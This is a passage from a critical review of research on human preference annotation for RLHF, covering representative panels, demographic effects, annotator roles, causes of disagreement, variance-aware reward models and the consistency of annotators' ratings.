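where $k$ is the panel size, $\pi_i$ is annotator $i$'s chance of selection and $L_i$ is the average loss on that person's comparisons. Someone with a 30% chance therefore counts three times as much as someone with a 10% chance. This loss equals the Hard Panel loss averaged over every panel the lottery might have drawn.

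The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes by direct preference optimisation. They tested them against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. These are the results for the largest model, with eight billion parameters. The last column gives the share of head-to-head comparisons each version won against the others, including the untrained model.

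| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Share won |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 61.5% |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 53.0% |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 50.1% |
| All annotators, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 48.2% |
| None (untrained model) | – | – | – | 37.2% |

In direct comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the one trained on all annotators 61.8% of the time. The Soft Panel model did so 52.0% of the time, with a confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%. Sana and colleagues conclude that matching annotators to the population brings a model closer to the population's values.

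The gap between the two panels makes it doubtful that demographic balance produced the gain. Both have the same target demographic mix, and the Soft Panel loss is the average Hard Panel loss, so weighting should have produced much of the same gain if balance were the cause. Its advantage was only two percentage points, compared with nearly twelve for the Hard Panel. Even those two points may have another cause, since weighting also made each person's total weight independent of how many comparisons they had supplied.

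Extra passes through the training data, and not only demographics, may have helped the Hard Panel. All versions were trained for the same number of steps, so the models saw the smaller datasets many more times, and the ranking in the table follows the number of passes. Sana and colleagues tested for this by shortening training on the two small datasets until the model's weights had changed about as much as in the other versions. The ranking stayed the same, although the models still saw the small datasets about 12 and 7 times. A better control would be a random group of 145 PRISM annotators with no quotas, which the study did not include.

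It also drew only one panel, so the confidence intervals reflect variation in the test but not in who was drawn. Only 56 of the 145 people representing the American public came from PRISM's US study. The next largest group, 27 people, came from the UK. A churchgoing, married, 50-year-old Briton may meet the same quotas as an American but have quite different views on guns or healthcare.

### Training on one group at a time

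A more direct test is to train separate models on ratings from different groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, on five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, so many of the answers were offensive. On average, about three people rated each answer.

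Ali and colleagues report that men found answers "18% less toxic" than women did, but their regression gives an odds ratio of 0.82, which is a smaller difference. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35% of men would. Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than white participants (odds ratio 1.44), as did conservatives compared with liberals (1.27). Country made no significant difference on any of the five scales. Across the five regressions, 7 of 70 demographic coefficients were significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce three or four.

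The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 1 and marked whether it was emotionally aware. Models trained on women's ratings scored an average of 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. That gap is about a seventh of the 0.242 by which training on everyone's ratings had reduced toxicity.

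For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Each gap is about five more answers in every hundred, which is large compared with the 0.083 that training on everyone's ratings achieved. But which group's models score higher depends on the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini. Black and conservative participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers, and they might also see more than GPT-4o-mini did in the models trained on their ratings. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the automated scores 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whose idea of emotional awareness the scores reflect.

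Technical choices mattered more than the difference between men and women, at least for toxicity. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and two-point ratings by 0.198. Ali and colleagues created the shorter scales by merging points on the five-point scale and, for the two-point scale, dropping neutral ratings. The comparison therefore measures the effect of discarding detail from existing ratings, and people who see only two options might choose differently.

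The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and using one randomly chosen rating per answer by 0.146. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 0.039. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is a useful signal and that preserving it makes models safer.

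Much of the result has a simpler explanation, since the benefit seems to come mainly from using every rater's rating. Raters differed on about 85% of the answers, so requiring consensus discarded most of the data. Majority voting works badly with three raters and five options. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4, for example, have no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random, which is the same as picking one rater. Averaging the ratings, which also erases the disagreement, reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping all the individual ratings.

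### What annotators are for

Whether an unrepresentative pool is a fault depends on the role annotators are meant to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such roles, which developers often mix up.

In the first, which Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. If an annotator gets a case "wrong", the designers can overrule them. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT fits this description, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers.

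The second role of annotators is to supply evidence, because they may know things the designers do not. Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. For example, a food scientist knows how long cooked rice keeps, while a cross-section of the public collectively knows how many people find a joke offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 project in this evidence role because of the freedom it gave its annotators.

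The third role is authority, where the annotators' choice gives developers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, much as a jury's verdict binds people who would have decided otherwise. A single freelancer lacks this authority. Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative selection of the public, and that the developer probably also has to agree to follow its decisions.

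Each role calls for a different pool and a different reading of low agreement:

| Role | Suitable annotators | What disagreement may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who can predict what the designers would choose | Annotators have misunderstood what the designers want |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Someone is wrong, or the question is hard |
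| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Members have voted differently |

Anthropic's 63% agreement rate would be a bad result for extension, but it might be an accurate measurement of public taste.

Coyne warns against combining roles that conflict. A company that removes annotators for disagreeing with its staff, then presents the remaining labels as the public's view, defeats its own purpose. It may also appear to have passed responsibility for the model's behaviour to the public while keeping control of the outcome. PRISM's participants have no authority over a model's behaviour, even after Sana and colleagues' lottery, because they volunteered for a paid study and no developer had agreed to follow their choices. A lottery among them can at most improve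 an estimate of what Americans want.

Coyne proposes asking separate questions about different qualities and giving them to different annotators. The company could decide on tone, experts could check a medicine's dosage, and a representative body could decide whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. Current comparisons usually ask for one overall choice, so in the rice example a single click combines a judgement of fact with a judgement of style. Separate questions would keep the two apart but cost more. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh friendliness against accuracy, and Coyne accepts that this raises the same question of who should decide.

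### The case for demographic quotas

*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, compares collecting preference data to running a survey. It recommends that developers define the population they want to serve, recruit with quotas, and use several recruitment channels to reach people a single platform misses. It also recommends recording annotators' backgrounds so that researchers can later correct imbalances by weighting.

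There is fairly strong evidence that demographics explain little about what a particular person prefers. In PRISM, people who asked the same question wanted different replies, and in the YouGov survey every country had people on all sides. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within groups using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the four political and ethnic groups. With agreement this low, knowing that a rater is a woman leaves most of the uncertainty about her rating.

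This limits how far quotas can change a model. Suppose a developer cuts the share of men among its annotators from 70% to 50%. Ali and colleagues found a toxicity gap of 0.035 between models trained on men's and women's ratings, so if the effect is proportional, toxicity would change by 0.007. That study used only prompts about gender, where a difference between men and women ought to be easiest to find.

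Quotas can still help estimate a population's average, even if demographics predict individual preferences only weakly. If two groups differ by five percentage points, leaving one out biases the estimate no matter how much people vary within each group. Some groups, notably people aged 65 or over, were also almost entirely missing from the surveys of the early teams. In Kirk and colleagues' simulations, a panel of one ethnic group could choose acceptably for the whole population but badly for the people it left out.

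Quotas correct only for the characteristics that researchers record. A 70-year-old who does paid tasks on Prolific counts towards the quota for older people but may be much more comfortable with computers than most people that age. Xu and colleagues' other main recommendation, that developers publish each annotator's labels, may therefore be more useful than the quotas. With enough labels per person, researchers can look for groups of people who make similar choices, whatever their age or ethnicity. Community Alignment's median of 67 comparisons per annotator makes this more practical than PRISM's 19.

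If annotators exercise authority, the objection is largely irrelevant. The case for the right to vote does not depend on whether a citizen's sex or age predicts their ballot. People excluded from a decision can reasonably complain even if including them would not have changed the result. But this argument supports quotas only where a developer has given the panel a decision to make.

Proportional representation may not be enough to detect harm. Coyne draws on the argument that sometimes only people in a particular situation can foresee how an answer will hurt them. Suppose such people make up 5% of a perfectly representative pool and always reject answer B, while everyone else is indifferent and picks at random. Answer A then wins 52.5% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a score only 0.1 higher. The reward model treats the two answers as nearly equal, although everyone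 with a reason to choose preferred A. To give these people more influence, the developer would have to ask them separately or weight their labels more heavily than their share of the pool.

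## Why several annotators disagree about the same pair of answers

Age, gender and nationality predict only a little of what a person prefers, so most disagreement between annotators must have other causes. Researchers can look for these causes by reading the pairs of answers on which annotators disagree. This requires several labels for each pair, but developers usually pay for only one.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, studies two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. The first, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs with four annotators each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four have a graduate degree in a relevant field and two are ordinary crowdworkers. They mark one answer as clearly or slightly better, or declare a tie, and about 26% of their judgments are ties. The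 second dataset, Nvidia's HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and *Diverging Preferences* treats a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a strong one. It also restores the most disputed pairs, which Nvidia had left out of its public release.

"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" calls a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one of them felt strongly. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or about 31% of the two combined. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

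Like Anthropic's 63% agreement rate, these shares could reflect either mistakes or differences of opinion. If annotators had the same opinion about every pair but each clicked the wrong answer 10% of the time, four annotators would still disagree on 34% of pairs, and three on 27%. To distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion, the researchers had to look at the answers.

### Ten causes of disagreement

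Zhang and colleagues used 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair can have more than one cause. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Underspecified task | Several valid readings | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe yourself, or act like one? | 20% | 22% |
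| Response style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | More or less technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
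| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Attempting a garbled sum, or saying that it can't be evaluated | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Different ways to reject the premise of a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
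| Errors | False or broken answers | The wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. Errors in the answers still played a part in about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 cases. An error can divide annotators because some miss it or because they disagree about how much it matters.

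The researchers assigned the causes themselves and agreed with each other only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). A more serious weakness is that they examined only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Almost any two answers differ in length or layout, so the researchers could easily have attributed a disagreement caused by a careless click to "length". Applying the same list to pairs on which annotators agreed would have shown whether these differences are more common where annotators disagree. The evidence is better for unclear prompts and refusals, which occur in fewer pairs.

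### How reward models handle a split vote

Developers who have several labels for a pair usually keep only the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on these majority labels and others on every individual label, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when people disagree about which is better.

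The models' scores reflected disagreement poorly. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores put the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, larger than for disagreements overall. A small gap also failed to identify the most divisive pairs. When a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels scored one such pair and one that annotators agreed on, the divisive pair had the smaller gap 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and training on every label did not help.

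On MultiPref, a language model acting as judge picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). When annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request, the judge favoured the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Such a judge is therefore likely to give lower marks to a model that refuses whenever a substantial minority would want it to.

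The PostgreSQL prompt shows what a majority vote discards. PostgreSQL is a database program that people operate by typing commands. Answer A describes the server in the first person ("I am designed to be robust..."), while answer B displays a command prompt and waits for input. Suppose 100 people judge this pair, and another 100 judge two nearly identical answers to some other question:

| Pair | Strongly B | Slightly B | Tie | Slightly A | Strongly A |
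|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PostgreSQL | 45 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 30 |
| Nearly identical answers | 14 | 26 | 32 | 20 | 8 |

B gets the most votes in both pairs, so both enter the training data as "B chosen, A rejected", with no record of the 30 people who strongly wanted A.

Training on all the individual choices is better. If the developer leaves out ties, the Bradley–Terry formula puts B ahead by ln(54/38), or 0.35, on the PostgreSQL pair and by ln(40/28), or 0.36, on the other. Both gaps are suitably small, but they are nearly identical even though one group is sharply divided and the other hardly cares. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the formula can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

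### Predicting the spread of opinion

The alternative that Zhang and colleagues trained gives each answer a bell curve of possible scores, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, instead of a single score. The difference between two answers then follows another bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

Here ρ accounts for one person's tendency to score similar answers alike, and the researchers estimated it from the share of ties. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the curves until the area in each band matches the share of annotators who gave that label.

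For the PostgreSQL pair, the best fit is a mean difference of about 0.9 in B's favour, with a standard deviation of 4.6. For the nearly identical answers, the mean difference is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The developer can see from the larger standard deviation that the PostgreSQL pair is divisive, and could remove it or train the language model to ask what the user wants. But if the developer trains the language model only on the means, B still gets the higher score and the 30 people are no better off.

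This model predicted individual choices about as well as the standard one (66.4% accuracy on MultiPref, compared with 66.3%). It identified the more divisive of two pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A variant that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These results improve on models that do no better than guessing, but a detector that is wrong more than a third of the time would discard many good pairs and keep many disputed ones.

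The method also requires information about how strongly people felt. Fang and colleagues prove that the spread cannot be estimated from plain "A or B" labels alone, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They therefore add two rough judgements of each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, the standard deviation equals the distance between the two thresholds. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it good, the standard deviation is twice that distance. Adding these judgements improved results on four datasets, including MultiPref. However, the judgements in those tests came from other reward models and AI judges, so the estimated spread depends partly on machine ratings.

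A single bell curve may also be the wrong shape for annotators' scores, because it has only one peak, in the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which uses the HelpSteer2 disagreements, reports that the scores often fall into clusters or opposing camps. Its model can predict several peaks.

### The same answers in two formats

If unclear prompts cause disagreement, annotators should disagree on the same prompts however the researcher asks the question. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this with 720 items from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two annotators from a group of 33 computer science students judged each item. They rated single answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two answers side by side. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

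Annotators agreed about as much when they rated single answers as when they compared two. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives large differences more weight than small ones, was 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. When the researchers converted the single ratings into preferences, kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct comparisons. This counts against the common belief that comparisons produce more reliable labels than ratings.

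Annotators disagreed about mostly different items in the rating and comparison formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two of its labels were at least three points apart, which was true of about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. They conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the item.

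This conclusion is too strong for the data. The overlap was higher than the roughly 0.11 expected by chance, so the items did have some effect. With only two annotators per item, one careless rating can make a clear item look ambiguous in one format and not in the other. Such random errors would keep the overlap low even if some items were truly harder than others. Ten or twenty annotators per item would give a much fairer test.

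The study also compared human annotators with language models, but it did not compare different groups of people. The models, which had up to eight billion parameters, mostly agreed closely with each other. Kappas were above 0.8 for most pairs of models when the researchers inferred preferences from the probability each model assigned to an answer. But the items on which the models disagreed had almost no overlap (below 0.07) with those that divided the students, so AI labels are a poor way to find the questions that divide people.

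### Three psychiatrists

Developers often hire specialists for difficult subjects, hoping that people with the same training will reach the same judgement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate answers to invented messages about mental health. The 360 answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After 90 minutes of practising with the scales, each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

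The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than between raters or from error. Reliability for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD.

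The experts agreed least on "boundaries", or how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI. Their agreement was below chance level, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

Interviews showed that the experts disagreed because they applied different standards. Expert C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. In general, Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, Expert B asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and Expert C put most weight on the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion would not remove the disagreement, because to reach agreement someone would have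 to give up a defensible clinical philosophy.

The interviews are convincing evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries on principle. They explain less about the other qualities, since each psychiatrist rated each answer only once and nobody knows how consistent their ratings would have been if they had repeated them. The account of Expert C's outlook is also uncertain, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every quality but treats Expert C's high scores for potential harm as a sign that Expert C saw more danger.

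These figures probably overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree when choosing between two answers. If Expert A gives both answers a 4 and Expert C gives both a 2, they differ on every rating, but neither has a reason to prefer one answer to the other. Comparing answers removes the effect of constant differences in strictness, which account for much of the disagreement about boundaries. Still, the study shows that experts can disagree even after training on a shared scale.

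### When several answers are acceptable

Annotators may also choose differently between two answers that they would all accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer. If everyone accepts both but 80% find 1957 more natural, the Bradley–Terry formula scores it 1.39 higher than 1963. The difference would be the same if 80% thought 1963 was wrong.

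Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about local life, including religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer acceptable or not acceptable. Participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Choosing only one answer for each of these prompts would discard other acceptable ones.

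For example, one prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Their written reasons suggest they had thought about the second answer and were not approving everything they saw.

The figure of 79% reflects how readily participants accepted answers, rather than any special consensus on particular ones. They accepted 65% of all answers. If each judgement had been an independent draw with that chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. This readiness to accept answers still matters for preference labels, because when annotators must choose between two acceptable answers, one is recorded as "rejected".

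Asking annotators whether each answer is good enough before asking which is better would prevent this. Their responses to the first question could train a reward model to avoid bad answers, and their responses to the second could train it to choose among good ones. A slight preference for one answer would then not count as a judgement that the other had failed.

### The case for reducing disagreement

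The strongest evidence for clearer instructions comes from labelling hate speech, not from comparing model answers. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups, which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
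| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no difference, but detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. A developer could write similar guidelines for many of the causes that Zhang and colleagues list, telling annotators how long an answer should be, when it should use headings and how it should handle an ambiguous request. The developer could even settle the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries by requiring every answer to state that it comes from an AI.

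Developers have good reason to want annotators to apply a written rule instead of their own tastes. A model has to give some answer to each prompt, and users and regulators can read and criticise a rule far more easily than an average of many people's tastes. Consistent labels also cost less, because the developer needs fewer of them per pair.

Researchers can also reduce disagreement by filtering the labels after they are collected. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. For each pair, they kept the three labels that agreed most. If even these were too far apart, they dropped the pair, judging that it was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something. The remaining labels have a weighted kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.39 for the unfiltered HelpSteer2 scores. Reward models trained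 on them did very well on standard tests, but a comparison with unfiltered data is needed to tell whether the filtering itself helped.

The kappa of 0.89 shows little about how well the annotators agreed, because the researchers selected labels that agreed. If five people each toss a coin, at least three will always get the same result. Keeping only those three results would give perfect agreement on labels that contain no information.

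Clearer instructions can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how UCLA researchers sought consistent labels for violence on television. Their scheme produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), rewriting the most disputed parts of the instructions for AI judges of text summaries raised agreement between the judges by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, but brought them no closer to human experts. Human annotators might respond differently, but the result suggests that agreement shouldn't be the only test of new instructions.

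### The case for keeping it

Developers need the individual labels to see how annotators disagree, because a majority label records only the most common choice. If 45 people strongly want a command prompt and 30 strongly want a description, the best reply may be a clarifying question or an answer that covers both readings. In the psychiatrists' case, averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, a judgement that neither expert made. Jafari and colleagues call such averaging a policy choice.

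A developer who keeps every annotator's label can still take a majority vote later, but nobody can recover the minority's choices from a single majority label. Röttger and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whether a dataset should apply one belief or record many. If the instructions do neither, as when they briefly ask annotators to pick the "better" answer, later users cannot tell whether annotators disagreed because they held different values or because they guessed differently about what the researchers wanted.

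Kraus and Kroll would handle disagreement differently depending on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so they treat disagreement about it as error. Judging whether a remark is sexist draws on people's experiences and beliefs, so they would keep the disagreement and recruit annotators who represent the eventual users. Preference labels for model answers are hard to classify this way because one choice often involves both kinds of question, as in the rice example.

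*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a compromise that filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeps differences of degree. If two annotators agree that answer A is good, but one calls B normal and the other calls it bad, the model learns from both labels. This preserves disagreement only when everyone picks the same winner, so it would not help with the PostgreSQL prompt, where people reasonably pick opposite winners.

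Keeping individual labels is the better default for matters of taste and value, while detailed guidelines work better where the developer has already decided what the model should do. The main argument against keeping individual labels is that four labels on one pair cost about as much as one label on each of four pairs, and a reward model may learn more from four different pairs. A developer could reasonably collect several labels for a sample of pairs, use them to find the kinds of prompt people disagree about, and pay for single labels elsewhere.

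A developer who keeps every label also keeps the annotators' mistakes. If each person gave only one label, the developer cannot tell a careless mistake from a considered minority view.

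## The same annotator rating similar material differently

Asking the same person again is one way to tell a mistake from a minority view. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They argue that developers have put great effort into combining people's preferences without first checking that the labels record preferences at all.

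### Opinions that form when somebody asks

The argument comes from survey research. In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many people on many issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was close to zero. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion but had answered anyway, and he called such answers non-attitudes. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change dramatically when "don't know" is an option. Even well-informed people give such answers to questions they have never considered.

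The psychologist Paul Slovic described in "The Construction of Preference" (1995) how people often have no ready-made preference and work one out when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. The wording of a question can therefore change their choice. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. An annotator judging a cautious answer might think of tact on one day and evasiveness on another, and so rate similar answers differently.

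Ghafouri and colleagues use this research to distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude comes from someone with no real opinion. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot, so it may change with the wording or context. A measurement artifact reflects a fault in the task or in how the annotator did it, such as misunderstanding the scale. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do.

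They test whether an annotator's scores are consistent. They suspect a non-attitude if the scores change when the same item is repeated, and a constructed preference if the scores change with the wording. The test cannot detect when annotators understand the question differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both pass every check.

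### Repeated messages in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar messages from the same person, using software that measures how close two texts are in meaning. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's scores differed by 15 or more points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, whose participants rated chatbot replies with a slider, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, with an average gap of 34 points.

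Most of the 136 pairs were not true repeats. The messages were identical in 135 pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65 and came from the same model in only 44. In just over half of the pairs, therefore, participants had given different scores to different replies, as the study asked them to do.

The researchers read the 44 exact repeats and sorted them into their four categories:

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
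|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
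| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use for training |

Their most striking example is the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?", which one annotator scored 10, 50 and 100. They argue that no plausible preference could explain these scores. Three scores make three pairs, so this greeting probably accounts for three of the 44 cases.

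The slider may explain some of these gaps. Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers from participants, so nobody could aim for an exact score. Yet four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some of these scores may come from people who never moved it.

Some of the repeats may also have appeared on the same screen. After the opening message, PRISM showed two replies from one model side by side, and for a routine message they could be identical. In one example, a participant thanks the model for helpful advice, and the same reply, which mentions the participant's investments, is scored once at 100 and once at 50. Such a specific reply is unlikely to have come up in two separate conversations, so the participant probably saw both copies at once and may have moved only one of the sliders.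 The gap between the scores would then be a measurement error, although Ghafouri and colleagues treat the repeats as ratings from different occasions.

The researchers classified only inconsistent pairs, which excluded stable preferences, so the finding that 57% of cases were non-attitudes doesn't apply to PRISM's ratings as a whole. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common each category is overall. They also don't report how many exact repeats people scored consistently. The 683 pairs could include anywhere from 44 to 591 exact repeats, so the rate of inconsistency on exact repeats could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

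Ghafouri and colleagues classified an inconsistency as a non-attitude largely because they could think of no plausible preference about its content. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar messages fell into this category. They take this as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but it mostly follows from how they defined non-attitudes.

An appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM, with the median annotator inconsistent on 56% of pairs, compared with the pooled rate of 20%. The 20% is based on 683 pairs from about 388 people, while the 56% is based on a wider set of 43,933 pairs from nearly 1,400 people. The pooled rate in the wider set was 55%, so the gap comes from the different sets of pairs rather than from comparing a median with a pooled rate.

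The wider set probably consists mostly of pairs of different replies to the same message. Four replies to an opening message make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations give up to 48,066 pairs, close to the size of the wider set. If so, a participant who scored one model's reply 80 and another's 40 would count as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the median is higher in PRISM than in PluriHarms (37%) because judging a reply involves more considerations than judging harm. A simpler explanation is that the PRISM figure largely measures how differently participants scored the models' replies.

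### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The second dataset contains ratings of harm rather than preferences between answers. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, showed 150 requests to 100 people in the United States. Participants imagined that an AI assistant gave a helpful, accurate response to each request, and rated the harm from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores within seven pairs of similar requests. The same annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (36%).

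However, Li and colleagues had designed similar requests to differ in harm. A language model wrote 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the final dataset included at most two of them. Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of the seven pairs to be equivalent. In one of the other four pairs, the first request asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Annotators scored the second request 23 points higher on average.

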